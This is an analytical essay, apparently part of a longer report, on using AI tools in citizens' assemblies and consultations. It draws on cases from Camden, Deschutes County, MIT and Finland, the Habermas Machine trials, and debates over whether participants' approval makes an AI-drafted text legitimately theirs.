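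Demos selected and managed the technology, and also set up the AI Ethics Board that oversaw how the project bought and used AI. The council gave input but says it took no part in deciding which tools to try. It carried out its own assessments of data protection, AI risk and equality after holding two workshops with residents on the use of AI. A separate board of officials and national experts, chaired by a councillor, reviewed the content of the sessions. Even so, it is hard to tell whom a resident should hold responsible for a faulty analysis, because Demos ran the tools but the council was going to act on the results.

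The first round ran from 22 September to 26 October 2025. More than 1,200 residents answered one question about what would matter most if they or someone they loved needed care and support. They used the survey platform Remesh through an open link without signing in, and could win £1,000 in a prize draw. They spent an average of 11 minutes on it and contributed 2,235 priorities. About 59% had never taken part in a council decision. Women made up 67% of participants and men 29%, despite efforts to reach more men.

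After answering, residents saw a random selection of other people's answers and voted on them. Remesh's software uses these votes to predict how people would vote on the answers they did not see, and estimates which answers have the broadest support. With more than 2,000 answers and 11 minutes per person, most of a consensus ranking would have come from predicted votes. Camden Council decided not to use the predictions or the consensus analysis because the provider had not resolved the council's technical queries. The project worked with ten themes, led by choice and control, affordability and fair funding, and quality and safety of care. The council does not say in its process report whether staff or software grouped the answers into these themes.

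For the second round, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that runs civic lotteries, drew a panel of 50 from nearly 800 first-round participants who had expressed interest. Forty-one attended three online sessions in November and December and received the London Living Wage. They heard from experts on Zoom and then moved to PSi, an audio-only platform where small groups discuss a few ideas and vote on them. The software removes the ideas with the fewest votes, and new groups discuss the rest.

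This worked tolerably for the ten themes but badly for the panel's own proposals for action, which the project had condensed from 142 to 71. PSi calculates discussion times from the number of ideas, so participants got four ten-minute rounds. Each participant could discuss only some of the proposals, and many proposals dropped out before most of the panel had considered them. The council later called the ranking of proposals "premature" and said that the exercise "lacked sufficient rigor". It had more confidence in the theme ranking because a larger share of the panel had discussed each theme.

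PSi was also supposed to reduce the need for human facilitators. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, a blog post written during the trial, describes participants sitting in silence at first and then learning to run their own discussions. Between 83% and 93% said they had opportunities to share their views in these sessions, but one participant reported that two others "hardly said a word". Demos concluded that the question was still open. Camden Council said the format was not fit for its purpose, still needed some facilitation and was harder to use than Zoom. The platform's AI analysis was less mature than the council had expected, and staff had to check its findings by hand.

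A third tool, KnowMore, was a generative AI assistant that CASM Technology had built for Waves. It answered questions using a fixed collection of policy documents and data, and cited its sources. Hardly anyone used it. Participants said they lacked time, did not find it useful, did not think to use it or felt unsure how. The panel could already ask invited experts about the same topics, so the assistant had little to add.

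Between 16 January and 8 February 2026, the project published a summary of the findings so far and asked all residents what the panel should consider next. It received 564 complete responses. About a quarter of them, roughly 150, came from people who had taken part in the first round, so the large majority of the 1,200 first-round participants never commented on the project's summary of their answers. Local charities and community groups also gave their views, and the project turned these into questions for the panel.

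Thirty panel members returned for three final sessions in February and March 2026, all on Zoom. Over 12 hours, they drafted, revised and finalised what they expected of individuals, communities, care workers, the council and central government. Each expectation followed a template that covered what the panel expected, why it mattered and how people would know it had happened. The panel had set its own consensus threshold at 73%, and every area passed with between 83% and 97% support.

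In the evaluation survey, 93% of the panel considered the outcome a fair reflection of the discussion. This is good evidence that the members recognised their own work. But the final panel did not include the 11 people who had left after the second round, and the question did not ask about the views of the 1,200 residents. The approval figures are for five broad areas, which contain 28 expectations in all. If members voted area by area, as the figures suggest, anyone who disliked a single expectation faced a milder version of the French convention's problem with voting in blocks. Unlike the French members, they could still amend the text during the vote.

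Camden therefore offers little evidence about AI drafting, but it does show that a council could run a large participation exercise without using much of the AI planned for it. The most productive sessions used ordinary video calls and human facilitators.

### Deschutes County: machine summaries, human wording

The Deschutes assembly was designed to keep AI further from the result. Its organisers included DemocracyNext, the American non-profit Healthy Democracy and MIT's Center for Constructive Communication. They sent 12,750 invitations and selected 30 delegates, who met over two weekends in September and October 2024. DemocracyNext's *Citizens' Assembly members get to work in Deschutes County, USA* describes the plan to record every conversation, including those in small groups, and anonymise the recordings so that people could speak freely. France's end-of-life convention had apparently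 not recorded its small groups.

At the second weekend, organisers showed delegates AI-generated summaries of what they had discussed two weeks earlier. The MIT Center for Constructive Communication's *CCC and DemNext take the first step towards developing a more transparent* (2024) presents this as a gain in transparency, because delegates could also see what other groups had discussed. The summaries may have influenced which ideas delegates remembered when they began to write. The center has not published a comparison that would show whether they did.

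The recommendations contain no AI wording. The Deschutes Civic Assembly on Youth Homelessness' *Key Recommendations* (2024) consists only of the delegates' own words, "with no additions, deletions, or edits by staff", apart from some explanatory text in italics. It includes the 22 recommendations that at least 75% of voting delegates supported, with the number of votes for each level of agreement. At most 22 delegates voted on any recommendation, although 30 had started. The lowest support for a recommendation that passed was 17 of 22 votes (77%).

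This strict rule made the recommendations harder to read. One, headed "Vocational schools and/or programs", gives reasons why young people need them but includes no action for anyone to take. Two others deal with the same school rule, which removes homeless students from the register after ten days' absence. Under one, schools would follow up each case (20 votes for), and under the other, staff could overrule the rule (19 votes for). Two more concern young people leaving foster care. An editor or a language model would probably have merged each pair. But readers would then not have seen the separate votes, and nobody would have voted on the merged version unless the organisers took it back to the delegates.

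Officials seem to have managed with the rough wording. In a February 2025 draft reply, the Deschutes County Board of County Commissioners (2025) noted that many of the recommendations were matters for the state, school districts or other bodies. In DemocracyNext's *A year of action in Deschutes County*, local organiser Josh Burgess says the county and the city of Bend issued formal responses by May 2025, and the school district sent one without being asked. Delegates who met again a year later were pleased with the cities' response and underwhelmed by the county's. Burgess helped set up the assembly and works with DemocracyNext, so this is an insider's account, but the responses are public record.

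### Using AI to find what a text leaves out

*An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) used recordings of a student assembly at MIT to compare what people said with what ended up in the text. The study is separate from the Deschutes project, although the same MIT center and DemocracyNext were behind both. The student assembly met in January 2025, according to the MIT Center for Constructive Communication's *CCC hosts its second Tech-Enhanced Student Assembly* (2025). Its 19 members spent three days considering how MIT could become a leader in campus sustainability. They drafted 29 recommendations and passed 16 with at least 80% support.

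Each student wore a microphone, which produced more than 40 hours of audio and 34 transcripts. The researchers then worked in four steps:

1. OpenAI's o3-mini model went through the transcripts and found 488 suggestions. The researchers refined its instructions three times, mainly to stop it from counting questions and remarks about procedure as suggestions.
2. Another model turned every suggestion and recommendation into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar numbers.
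3. The researchers picked out the 100 suggestions that were furthest in meaning from any recommendation. Of these, 54 proposed something concrete.
4. They read through the concrete ones and judged that 13 were practical, distinct ideas that the assembly had overlooked.

Most of the gap between the discussion and the text was therefore harmless. People had voiced general values, repeated one another or raised ideas they later dropped for good reasons. But 13 missed ideas are a lot compared with 16 successful recommendations. The count of 13 also depends on the researchers' judgement of what was practical, and they examined only 100 of the 488 suggestions this way.

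Poole-Dayan and colleagues also traced why students changed their votes. A proposal that MIT sell its fossil fuel investments passed a preliminary vote on the second day. On the third day, an expert explained that these investments were a tiny part of the university's endowment. Seven students withdrew their support and the proposal failed, even though it now allowed five years for the sale. One of them still valued the idea in principle but had come to see it as difficult and not very necessary. Three others said they had voted with the assembly's central question in mind. Someone who read only the final list could easily conclude that the students opposed selling.

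In this study, the researchers used AI after the event to help check a text that people had written, and the AI drafted nothing for the assembly. The researchers suggest that a live version could remind members of forgotten ideas while they are still drafting. However, members would have to accept constant recording, and Jäske and colleagues warn that analysing transcripts could affect how freely people speak.

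Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tested a live tool at what appears to have been the same student assembly. It transcribed the conversation and produced comments in the voice of affected people who were absent. Students and facilitators said it raised perspectives they had not considered, but they found some of its comments too general, as the Finnish participants had found ChatGPT's questions. The students and facilitators also worried about relying on AI to imagine other people's views.

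### A larger exercise without a meeting

Online voting can reach far more people than any of these assemblies. In September 2025, the Finnish innovation fund Sitra and the technology company Reaktor asked the public about AI. Nearly 6,500 people took part and the organisers published 194 statements, according to Sitra's *Demokraattinen tekoäly Suomessa* (2026). Participants could agree with a statement, disagree or skip it, much as on Polis. According to Sitra's *Summary*, the organisers did not aim for a perfectly representative group, and the exercise led to a rulebook for training AI models and governing AI in public services.

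High percentages in such an exercise can come from a minority of the participants. Sitra's *Finns expect the use of AI in public services to be transparent* reports that 92% disagreed that political decision-makers know enough about AI. The page gives a figure of 2,273 people, so at most about 2,500 of the 6,500 participants responded to that statement. Voting on statements also differs from approving rules later derived from them. Someone who agrees that AI in public services should be transparent may still object to how a particular rule defines transparency.

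### What the cases have in common

In all four assemblies, members decided on the final text and did much of the writing. Their high approval rates are therefore weak evidence of how people would receive a text worded entirely by AI. The Finnish assembly came closest to producing such a text, but its members rewrote the AI's list of facts and worked on the recommendations for another two days after ChatGPT had sorted them.

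The organisers or their partners also evaluated their own projects, and mostly surveyed people who had stayed to the end. Only the Finnish team ran a session without AI for comparison, but that session covered a different topic. The Finnish complaints about bland questions concern a model from 2024, and newer models may write sharper ones. The organisers banned editing of those questions, a rule that would cause trouble with any model.

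AI saved less work than the organisers had hoped. ChatGPT helped the Finnish assembly sort 120 recommendations, but correcting its list of facts took more time than the schedule allowed. In Camden, staff had to check PSi's analysis and help run discussions that the software was meant to make self-managing. Organisers who adopt such tools to shorten an assembly may cut the time members need to correct the tools' errors.

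The clearest failures came before the final draft, in material that members could not change or had too little time to discuss. A vote at the end does little to correct these failures. Finnish members could reword any fact or recommendation on the last weekend, but by then the experts had left without having to explain why Finland belongs to the electricity exchange.

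## The case that participants' approval makes the text theirs

The members of the Finnish assembly unanimously approved a statement that ChatGPT had helped to condense and sort. On one view of legitimacy, their vote made the statement theirs, and would have even if ChatGPT had written every sentence. People already treat many texts this way. A lease binds the tenant who signs it even though a lawyer wrote it, and members of parliament pass laws that professional drafters wrote.

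### The argument

The view rests on three premises:

1. The text comes from what the participants themselves contributed.
2. Every participant can criticise the draft and refuse it.
3. People who approve a text under a fair rule authorise it, whoever typed it.

If participants contributed nothing, they would only be consenting to someone else's proposal, as voters do in a referendum. If they could not refuse, the vote would be a formality. The premise about authorisation is the controversial one, because it makes authorship irrelevant. Its defenders can point to the French climate convention, where lawyers turned the citizens' proposals into legal language. If the citizens' vote made the lawyers' text the citizens' own, anyone who denies that a vote could do the same for a machine's text has to explain why.

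Even if the argument works, approval directly authorises a text only for the people who give it. Under an 80% threshold, up to ten members of a 50-person assembly may have voted against a recommendation issued in the assembly's name. Those members have accepted at most the voting rule, so it has to be one they had good reason to accept. People who did not take part have not authorised the text or accepted the rule.

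### Letting more people take part

Most people never take part in a citizens' assembly. The French climate convention had 150 seats, or about one for every 450,000 people in France. Landemore's *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?* starts from the idea that laws are legitimate only if they result from an inclusive exchange of reasons among equals. Such an exchange stops working somewhere between a few dozen and a few hundred people, so nearly everyone is excluded from it.

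The political scientist James Fishkin describes a "trilemma" between broad participation, political equality and meaningful deliberation. A referendum achieves the first two but involves little deliberation. A citizens' assembly offers equality and deliberation to very few people, and an open online forum lets anyone argue but favours people with time and confidence. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues asked whether AI mediation could ease these trade-offs. If software can read everyone's opinion and draft a text within seconds, many small groups could deliberate at once without a trained mediator for each.

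France's Great National Debate of 2019 was held without such help. It included around 10,000 town-hall meetings, and the government's website collected 1.9 million contributions, but Landemore estimates that only about 1.5% of the population took part. People who posted on the website could not reply to one another, and companies used automated text analysis to process their posts. The participants had no vote on the result.

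Landemore supports the argument from scale but not every conclusion others draw from it. She proposes AI for facilitation, translation, fact-checking and grouping arguments, but declines to consider it as a "mere aggregator of raw opinions" because legitimacy is supposed to come from people exchanging reasons. She gives DeepMind's early work on building a consensus from written opinions as an example of such aggregation.

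### What the Habermas Machine trials found

That work became the Habermas Machine, and its trials are the main evidence that people will accept a machine's draft as expressing their group's view. Tessler and colleagues collected the data in 2023 and published the results in 2024. The 5,734 participants were UK adults, mostly recruited through an online research platform, and they knew that an algorithm wrote the statements. The system used versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind language model that is now long out of date.

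| Comparison | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's statement or a human mediator's | 439, in 75 groups | 56% preferred the machine's |
| Revised statement or first statement | 1,692, in 349 groups | 64 to 68% preferred the revised one |
| Statements written with or without sight of the group's critiques | 245, in 50 groups | Groups ranked those written with the critiques higher |
| Reading one another's opinions, with no mediator | 372, in 75 groups | Groups became no less divided |
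| Full procedure with a representative sample | 200 | Endorsement was similarly high, and groups became less divided |

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers randomly picked one member of each six-person group, trained that person to write group statements and offered a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. Neither side could revise its draft after criticism, so the trial compared the machine's first drafts with those of briefly trained amateurs. It provides little evidence of how the machine would compare with a professional facilitator. But if approval is what makes a text legitimate, a machine only has to produce a text that people can knowingly accept, even if a professional could write a better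 one.

Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. They found no difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions, or in whether they included the minority's view.

The results on critiques support the claim that participants can change the text. The researchers had people write critiques and then rank statements without telling them which ones had been revised using those critiques. This was meant to rule out the possibility that people prefer a revised statement simply because they have put work into it. The groups preferred the revised statements.

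In two-thirds of cases, participants also said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had first written. In 60% of cases, they said their view had not changed. Together, these figures mean that in at least a quarter of cases people reported no change of mind and still preferred the group's wording to their own. The view that approval confers ownership predicts that people will recognize their own views in the group's text in this way. In the remaining third of cases, however, people thought their original opinion still expressed their view best.

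To study how the statements treated minorities, the researchers used a language model to rate each opinion and group statement on a scale from disagreement to agreement. They estimated how much the minority's opinions contributed to each statement's position. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The minority's criticism seems to have moved the text towards its view. However, the measure shows only which side a statement favours, not whether it includes the minority's reasons.

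Opinions within groups also converged. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split four to one scored 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. The majority gained supporters in 29 to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26%. Groups converged similarly when they had preferred a human mediator's statement, so the procedure may matter more than the machine. The researchers found no link between the side the machine's statements favoured and the side people moved towards.

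The representative sample took part in what the researchers called a virtual citizens' assembly. The Sortition Foundation recruited 200 people to match the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They discussed nine questions in small groups over three weekly one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. There was weaker evidence of movement on three other questions, including the minimum wage, and none on Brexit. The trial shows that the earlier results did not depend on the kind of people who join research platforms. But the participants heard no experts and did no fact-finding, which take up much of the time in a real assembly. No authority was going to act on their text either, so approving a mediocre statement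 had no consequences for them.

No independent team appears to have published a replication by December 2026. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports a related experiment with 276 people in 92 groups, but its AI facilitated the discussion rather than drafting the result. A current model would probably write better statements than Chinchilla and win more approval, but participants might not think any more carefully before approving them.

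### Approving changes to one's own idea

The case for approval is simplest when people review edits to their own writing. Laouris, Kovacevic and Hallside (2026), in *Enhancing structured democratic dialogues*, studied this in a structured dialogue, in which a small group answers a set question with short ideas, clarifies them and works out how they relate. The question was how humanity could protect itself from harm caused by AI. In autumn 2023, the organisers asked ChatGPT-4 to make one idea from each of 12 participants more specific, measurable, assignable to someone and relevant. The participants, many of them experts, could use, correct or ignore its edits.

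Seven of the 12 said the AI had improved their text "a lot" or more, and five answered "somewhat" or "not at all". Almost everyone thought it had helped make the idea measurable and state who should carry it out, but half thought it had not made the idea more specific. Laouris and colleagues conclude that most participants approved of the changes and about a third remained sceptical, though they add that the sceptics still endorsed organisers' use of AI revisions.

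That last claim is weaker than it sounds, because the questionnaire gave no option to do without AI. It asked how participants would consider using ChatGPT in a future dialogue and listed two options: editing their own text with it, or having the organisers do so and then reviewing the result. Five chose the first and seven the second. With only 12 people, one changed answer would also move any of these percentages by about eight points.

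The participants' edits are more informative than their ratings. ChatGPT sometimes left out a participant's original explanation, partly because it had no instruction to keep it, and participants put it back. They also deleted a closing summary and rearranged paragraphs. They could make these edits because they knew exactly what they had meant. Someone reviewing a text that merges 50 people's ideas can check only a small part of it this way.

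### Tired or deferential approval

People may approve a draft because they are tired, because everyone else seems content, or because they assume the software has read more carefully than they have. Laouris and colleagues warn that their own participants may have accepted suggestions passively.

In tests of an earlier version of the Habermas Machine, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), researchers sometimes gave the model only three or four of a group's five opinions without telling the participants. The people left out agreed with the resulting statements about half a point less than the others did on a seven-point scale. This confirms that the text depended on what people wrote. But half a point is a small drop for someone whose opinion the model never received, and those people rated the quality of the statements about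 as highly as everyone else did. A group could easily approve a text that ignored one member's opinion, possibly with that member's vote.

Approval is weaker still when nobody has to give it. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents interview people, then write opinions and rank statements on their behalf, often in discussions the users do not know about. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email directs them to an action that may misrepresent them. Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site's own system, only eight had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied. In one discussion, though, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents had written without consulting their users began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is", and 36 different people would be unlikely to all start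 that way.

Defenders can reply that silence doesn't count as approval, and that participants should have to engage with the draft. Participants in the Habermas Machine trials had to rank several statements and write a critique before making a final choice. Someone who has written a critique has probably read the draft. People also approve human-written drafts hastily, as the French convention's block votes showed.

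This is a good reply, but it weakens the argument from scale. AI can save the mediator's time, but as Low and colleagues point out, participants still have to read, write and come back. If each of a million people must study and criticise a draft, their attention limits how far the process can grow. If most of them don't, the text lacks the approval that was supposed to make it theirs, even though the process has more participants.

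Careful readers can also miss things. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), researchers asked people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among people who relied heavily on AI than among those who had none, though the heavy users may have cared less about the question to begin with. Even so, a shift towards neutral wording is easy to approve because neutral sentences give people little to object to.

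### The drafts that nobody saw

A vote for one draft does not show that people prefer it to the alternatives. Suppose a panel would approve either a text that closes a street to cars every weekend or one that closes it on the first Sunday of each month, because most members prefer both to making no recommendation. Whoever chooses which text goes to the vote then decides which policy the panel recommends.

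AI drafting makes this power easy to overlook, because a small change in the instructions can produce a different text. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement in ten discussions, with two AI models as judges. Statements from a model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9 out of 5 from the two judges for how readily officials could act on them. The statements that had won the agents' vote scored 2.2 and 1.5, but both judges considered them more representative. The judges disagreed widely about how much more representative they were, so only the direction is reasonably secure. General wording keeps everyone's support but gives officials less information, because naming an actor or a deadline gives some people a reason to object.

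High support doesn't show which text is better either. In *Agora* (2026), an experiment with a tool for teaching people to find consensus, participants' policy statements got about the same support, 70 to 75%, with or without the full tool, but those written without it were of lower quality. The software predicted these support levels, so real voters might have been more discerning.

Defenders can fairly say that no group has ever chosen among all possible texts, and that human drafters also decide what to show. In the main Habermas Machine trials, participants at least ranked several statements rather than voting on a single one. The sensible response is to let people add their own drafts. On Habermolt, an agent can submit a rival statement if it judges that an important position is missing. Low and colleagues found that the winning statements were more representative than those from any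 other method they tested, although they had expected poor results because agents would be trying to win as well as to represent their users.

### Consultations have no vote

Respondents to a public consultation do not approve the summary of what they said, so the argument does not apply to most consultations as they stand. The summary lacks the respondents' authority whether a model or a civil servant wrote it.

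An organiser could add an approval step by sending the draft summary to everyone who responded. When Camden invited comments on its interim findings, only about one in eight of the first-round participants answered. A vote among the few who return would show what the most committed respondents think of the summary, but it could not make the text belong to everyone who responded.

Alternatively, a panel picked by lot could check the summary against the responses and vote on it. France could have tried this in 2019, when 21 regional assemblies of about 100 people each met towards the end of the Great National Debate. On the first evening, the organisers showed them an hour of slides on the provisional results, but Landemore doubts that this influenced their discussions. A panel with more time and access to the original responses could do much better, but it would be approving the summary as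 an independent checker, and the respondents themselves still would not have authorised it.

### What a real approval step would need

Members need the power to amend the draft and enough time to do so. Members of the French convention could propose amendments, while the Finnish groups could not edit some of ChatGPT's questions. Members should also vote on recommendations one at a time, so that an unpopular measure cannot pass because it is bundled with a popular one.

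Members also need alternative drafts to choose from. A model can write these in seconds, so organisers have little excuse for presenting only one. They might offer a cautious text that most people can accept and a specific one that names who should act and by when. Any sizeable group of members should be able to add its own version. Organisers should also say beforehand what will happen if members reject every draft. If rejection would leave the assembly with no recommendation, members will be under pressure to approve something they dislike.

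The wording of the question also matters, because the 2022 experiment suggests that asking people whether a text is good will not reveal whose views it omits. Organisers could show members where the draft uses their contributions and ask each member whether it contains the point they most wanted to make. When someone asks for a correction, the record should show whether the draft misreported them or they have since changed their mind. Low and colleagues found that their own platform could not tell these apart. If the draft misreported one person, other people's views may need checking too, whereas a change of mind may simply mean that the discussion worked.

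Finally, the published text should record dissent, as the Deschutes report did by giving the votes on each recommendation. Organisers could also report how many members were absent and let outvoted members explain their votes in their own words. An official would then know which parts the whole group had authorised and which parts some members had refused.

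## The case that writing the text is part of deliberating

Amendments, rival drafts and recorded dissent only help once a draft exists. Some critics of AI drafting think that by then a group may already have missed the most important part of its work. Even after each member has formed an opinion, the members still have to form a position as a group. They do this by responding to one another's reasons, and much of this happens while they settle the wording.

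Suppose the members of a panel agree that a plan to close a street to cars should "protect local traders". When they try to write down how, they discover that some of them meant letting delivery vans through and others meant compensating shops for lost trade. A few thought the closure would bring in customers and that traders needed no protection. They had agreed only on the wording, so they now have to persuade one another or say openly that they disagree. If a model had collected their opinions in private and returned the same phrase, they might all have approved it without discovering that they disagreed.

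The critics can therefore answer the comparison with a lease. A tenant wants particular things from a landlord before a lawyer starts writing, whereas a group that has not talked has no shared wishes for a drafter to express. The critics can also explain why the lawyers at the French climate convention posed less of a threat. The citizens had spent months arguing about the measures those lawyers worked on, and then argued about the lawyers' version.

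### What Habermas's theory requires

Much of this criticism concerns the Habermas Machine, and some critics object to its name. Its designers summarize Habermas as saying that rational people will agree under ideal conditions. That summary leaves out how people must reach the agreement, which is most of his theory.

Habermas distinguished two ways of using language with other people. In strategic action, speakers try to get their way, for example by threats or clever framing. In communicative action, they make claims that others may challenge, and back them with reasons that others could accept. Under his "discourse principle", which builds on communicative action, a law or other norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a rational discourse. Such a discourse includes everyone who could make a relevant contribution and gives them all an equal chance to speak. Participants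 mean what they say, and they accept or reject claims only on the strength of the arguments.

Real debates never fully meet these conditions, so disagreement at the end of one is normal. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, points out that Habermas called consensus "unattainable" in a late essay, *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation* (2022). A debate that ends without agreement has not failed. But people have to be open to agreement, because otherwise they are only trying to impose their will. Palomo Hernández draws two more requirements from the theory. Results must stay open to challenge (fallibility), and participants must be able to dispute the topic and the rules as well as the answer (reflexivity).

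In its trials, the Habermas Machine did badly on reflexivity. The researchers wrote example questions, used a language model to generate the trial questions from them, and removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. Participants could not change the question or the procedure. Palomo Hernández accepts that this was a feature of the experiments, and that an assembly using the machine could choose its own questions. A more basic problem is that the vote always produced a winning statement, and a group had no separate way to declare its differences irreconcilable.

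The objection about fallibility is weaker. Palomo Hernández thinks the machine presents its final statement as the end of the debate, but the software doesn't stop a group from reopening the question later. Tessler and colleagues describe the machine's outputs as proposals that people can criticise, refine or reject. A statement could also record where the group still disagrees, which would partly solve the problem of having to choose one winning statement.

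Palomo Hernández is right that the designers' summary is too simple, but goes too far in denying that Habermas saw agreement as desirable. Under his discourse principle, validity depends on what everyone could agree to, even if no actual debate has to reach that agreement. Another critic, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra, reads Habermas much as the designers do. His 2024 post *Computation and Deliberation*, on the computing magazine blog BLOG@CACM, attributes to Habermas a "focus on rational consensus" that later theorists have moved beyond. The two critics therefore disagree about whether the machine follows Habermas too closely or not closely enough.

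They can still make the same complaint, because on either reading it matters whether people reached an agreement by weighing one another's reasons, and a high endorsement score cannot show that they did. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, also questions the nature of the agreement such a machine produces, while accepting that AI can benefit deliberation.

### People who never have to answer one another

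Palomo Hernández counts only four tasks for participants in the machine's procedure, who write twice and rank statements twice, always alone. The article compares this to the division of labour in a factory, where automation leaves people with small, repetitive tasks. It also objects that the procedure treats people's preferences as given and selects the text that best satisfies them, whereas deliberation should help people work out what their preferences ought to be.

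Part of this objection is out of date, because the article describes a system that adds up predicted levels of agreement, as the 2022 version did, whereas the later machine compares rankings. Participants' opinions also changed during the trials, but Palomo Hernández replies that these changes came from an algorithm's prediction of what people would accept rather than from an argument between equals.

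That reply is incomplete. The group statements did include some participants' reasons, which the others could criticise, but nobody had to respond to anyone in particular. Someone who wanted fewer people in prison could finish the exercise without answering a burglary victim in the same group.

Sætra argues that the most meaningful democratic work happens in meetings like that, because disagreement and emotion help people understand the values behind an opinion. The trials measured how far participants endorsed the statements and agreed with one another, but not whether they came to trust or respect those they disagreed with. We therefore cannot tell whether a popular statement resolved a conflict or was just worded in a way that hid it.

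In their reply to Sætra, Tessler and colleagues concede that trust, empathy and reciprocity are largely absent when people deal only with a machine. But they consider it an open empirical question whether people need these to write a good proposal or to stand by it later. Hostile groups trying to make peace may need trust more than a committee that has to agree on a document. Writing in private also reduces the pressure to say what others want to hear. In surveys after the trials, participants often said that they had learned about other viewpoints, and they almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt one. These answers are encouraging, but they don't show that participants came to respect the people who hold those viewpoints.

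Critics who praise friction must also account for the many people who say little in a group, as one participant noticed in Camden's audio-only sessions. If three confident members settle the wording while nine sit quietly, the nine haven't responded to anyone's reasons either. A system that asks everyone to write at least collects some input from all twelve.

Quiet members need a chance to write before a discussion, but they can still join in once it starts. *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, a DemocracyNext paper (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026), describes how assemblies in Japan have combined the two. After an expert has spoken, each member works alone, using a tool called Cartographer to answer questions about what they think and what they do not yet understand. Each table then looks at everyone's answers on a large screen before the discussion starts.

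Members can also discuss a machine's draft face to face. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a human facilitator could edit the draft before showing it to the group. In Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, a 40-person assembly worked in seven languages, and each member received an AI-generated summary in their own language at the end of the day, after facilitators had reviewed it. Chwalisz and colleagues see this as a starting point that the members could revise together. The chief executive of Dembrane, the company that made the tool, is one of the paper's four authors, so their assessment is not independent. The example still shows that AI can write a first version without keeping people apart. Most of Palomo Hernández's criticism applies to a procedure in which participants never meet, and organisers can use the same software in a different procedure.

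### What deliberators owe one another

People in the same room could still put their arguments to a chatbot instead of to one another. In *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, a workshop draft in political theory, Pressly (2026) considers whether an AI could be a full partner in democratic deliberation. To set aside the faults of current systems, Pressly imagines Citibot, a publicly owned chatbot that argues at least as well as a person, never loses patience and is free for everyone.

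Pressly concludes that even Citibot would not qualify. Citizens who argue about a law will all have to live under it, and they can hold one another to account for what they support. Each can also imagine having been born in the other's place. None of this is true of a chatbot. No court can punish it, and a user can close it when it becomes annoying, which is not possible with a difficult neighbour. Citizens also acknowledge each other as equals by giving each other reasons, and Pressly thinks this has value even when the discussion produces no result.

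The argument applies only indirectly to drafting, because a model that writes a group's statement need not be anyone's partner in deliberation, just as a minute-taker need not be. Pressly also accepts that using AI to analyse what citizens say may bring real gains. But a problem arises when members address their opinions only to the model. If the model revises a draft to accommodate an objection, the objector gets a better text but no answer from the other members.

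Defenders of AI drafting can point out that human secretariats already draft texts for members. In the European Commission's citizens' panels, for example, the organisers' team has combined the groups' proposals and compiled the final set for the vote. Members do not deliberate with the secretariat as equals either, and many never see it at work. Palomo Hernández admits that many objections to the Habermas Machine also apply to other organised forms of deliberation, but thinks AI makes the problems worse.

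This reply answers those who object only to machines, but it does not justify private drafting by a person or a model. If members should argue about how to combine their proposals, a secretariat that combines them overnight prevents that argument. A secretary can at least explain to members the next morning why two proposals became one and hear their objections. Organisers who use a model have to assign someone to do this.

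### Practice at deliberating

Chwalisz and colleagues argue that assemblies train participants in seven "deliberative muscles": self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. Vulnerability includes sharing feelings and tolerating conflict. Collaboration means moving from individual reasoning to a shared judgement, the ability members use most when they write a text together.

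To decide whether a tool builds or weakens these abilities, the paper borrows a test from the scientist David Krakauer: take the tool away and see what people can still do. People who have trained with an abacus can do arithmetic without one, so the abacus is "complementary". If an ability declines once the tool has gone, the tool is "competitive". Chwalisz and colleagues apply this to three kinds of automation:

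- Transcription and translation cost participants almost no practice.
- A first summary does some of their work, but they can question and revise it, so the loss may be worth accepting.
- Software that makes sense of the discussion for them removes the activity that the assembly was supposed to provide.

They are especially critical of the Habermas Machine and doubt that its procedure counts as deliberation. They object even more strongly to AI agents that deliberate in people's place, because users then practise none of the seven abilities. The Habermolt website is a working example of such agents, and one of the researchers behind it, Michiel Bakker, also helped develop the Habermas Machine. Low and colleagues present the move from AI mediators to AI representatives as a way to save people time.

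The evidence that AI drafting weakens a group's abilities is thin. One facilitator told a practitioners' meeting in May 2026 that clustering ideas into themes is "the heart of the process", and others have noticed participants' energy drop when AI takes over this work. Such reports deserve attention, but facilitators have a professional interest in the answer. The experiments that Chwalisz and colleagues cite are about individuals. In one from 2026, people who had used AI for as little as ten minutes on maths and reading tasks did worse once they lost access to it. Pressly cites an MIT study in which students who wrote essays with a language model became less inclined to evaluate its output critically. A group arguing about a recommendation may respond differently. Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly reason about a tool's likely effects because few researchers have measured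 them, and they call for long-term studies.

They also raise a good objection to their own argument. A calculator may weaken people's mental arithmetic but let them attempt harder mathematics. Similarly, members who do not have to sort through 120 overlapping recommendations may have more time to argue about the ten they disagree on. This benefit depends on organisers giving members that time rather than shortening the event.

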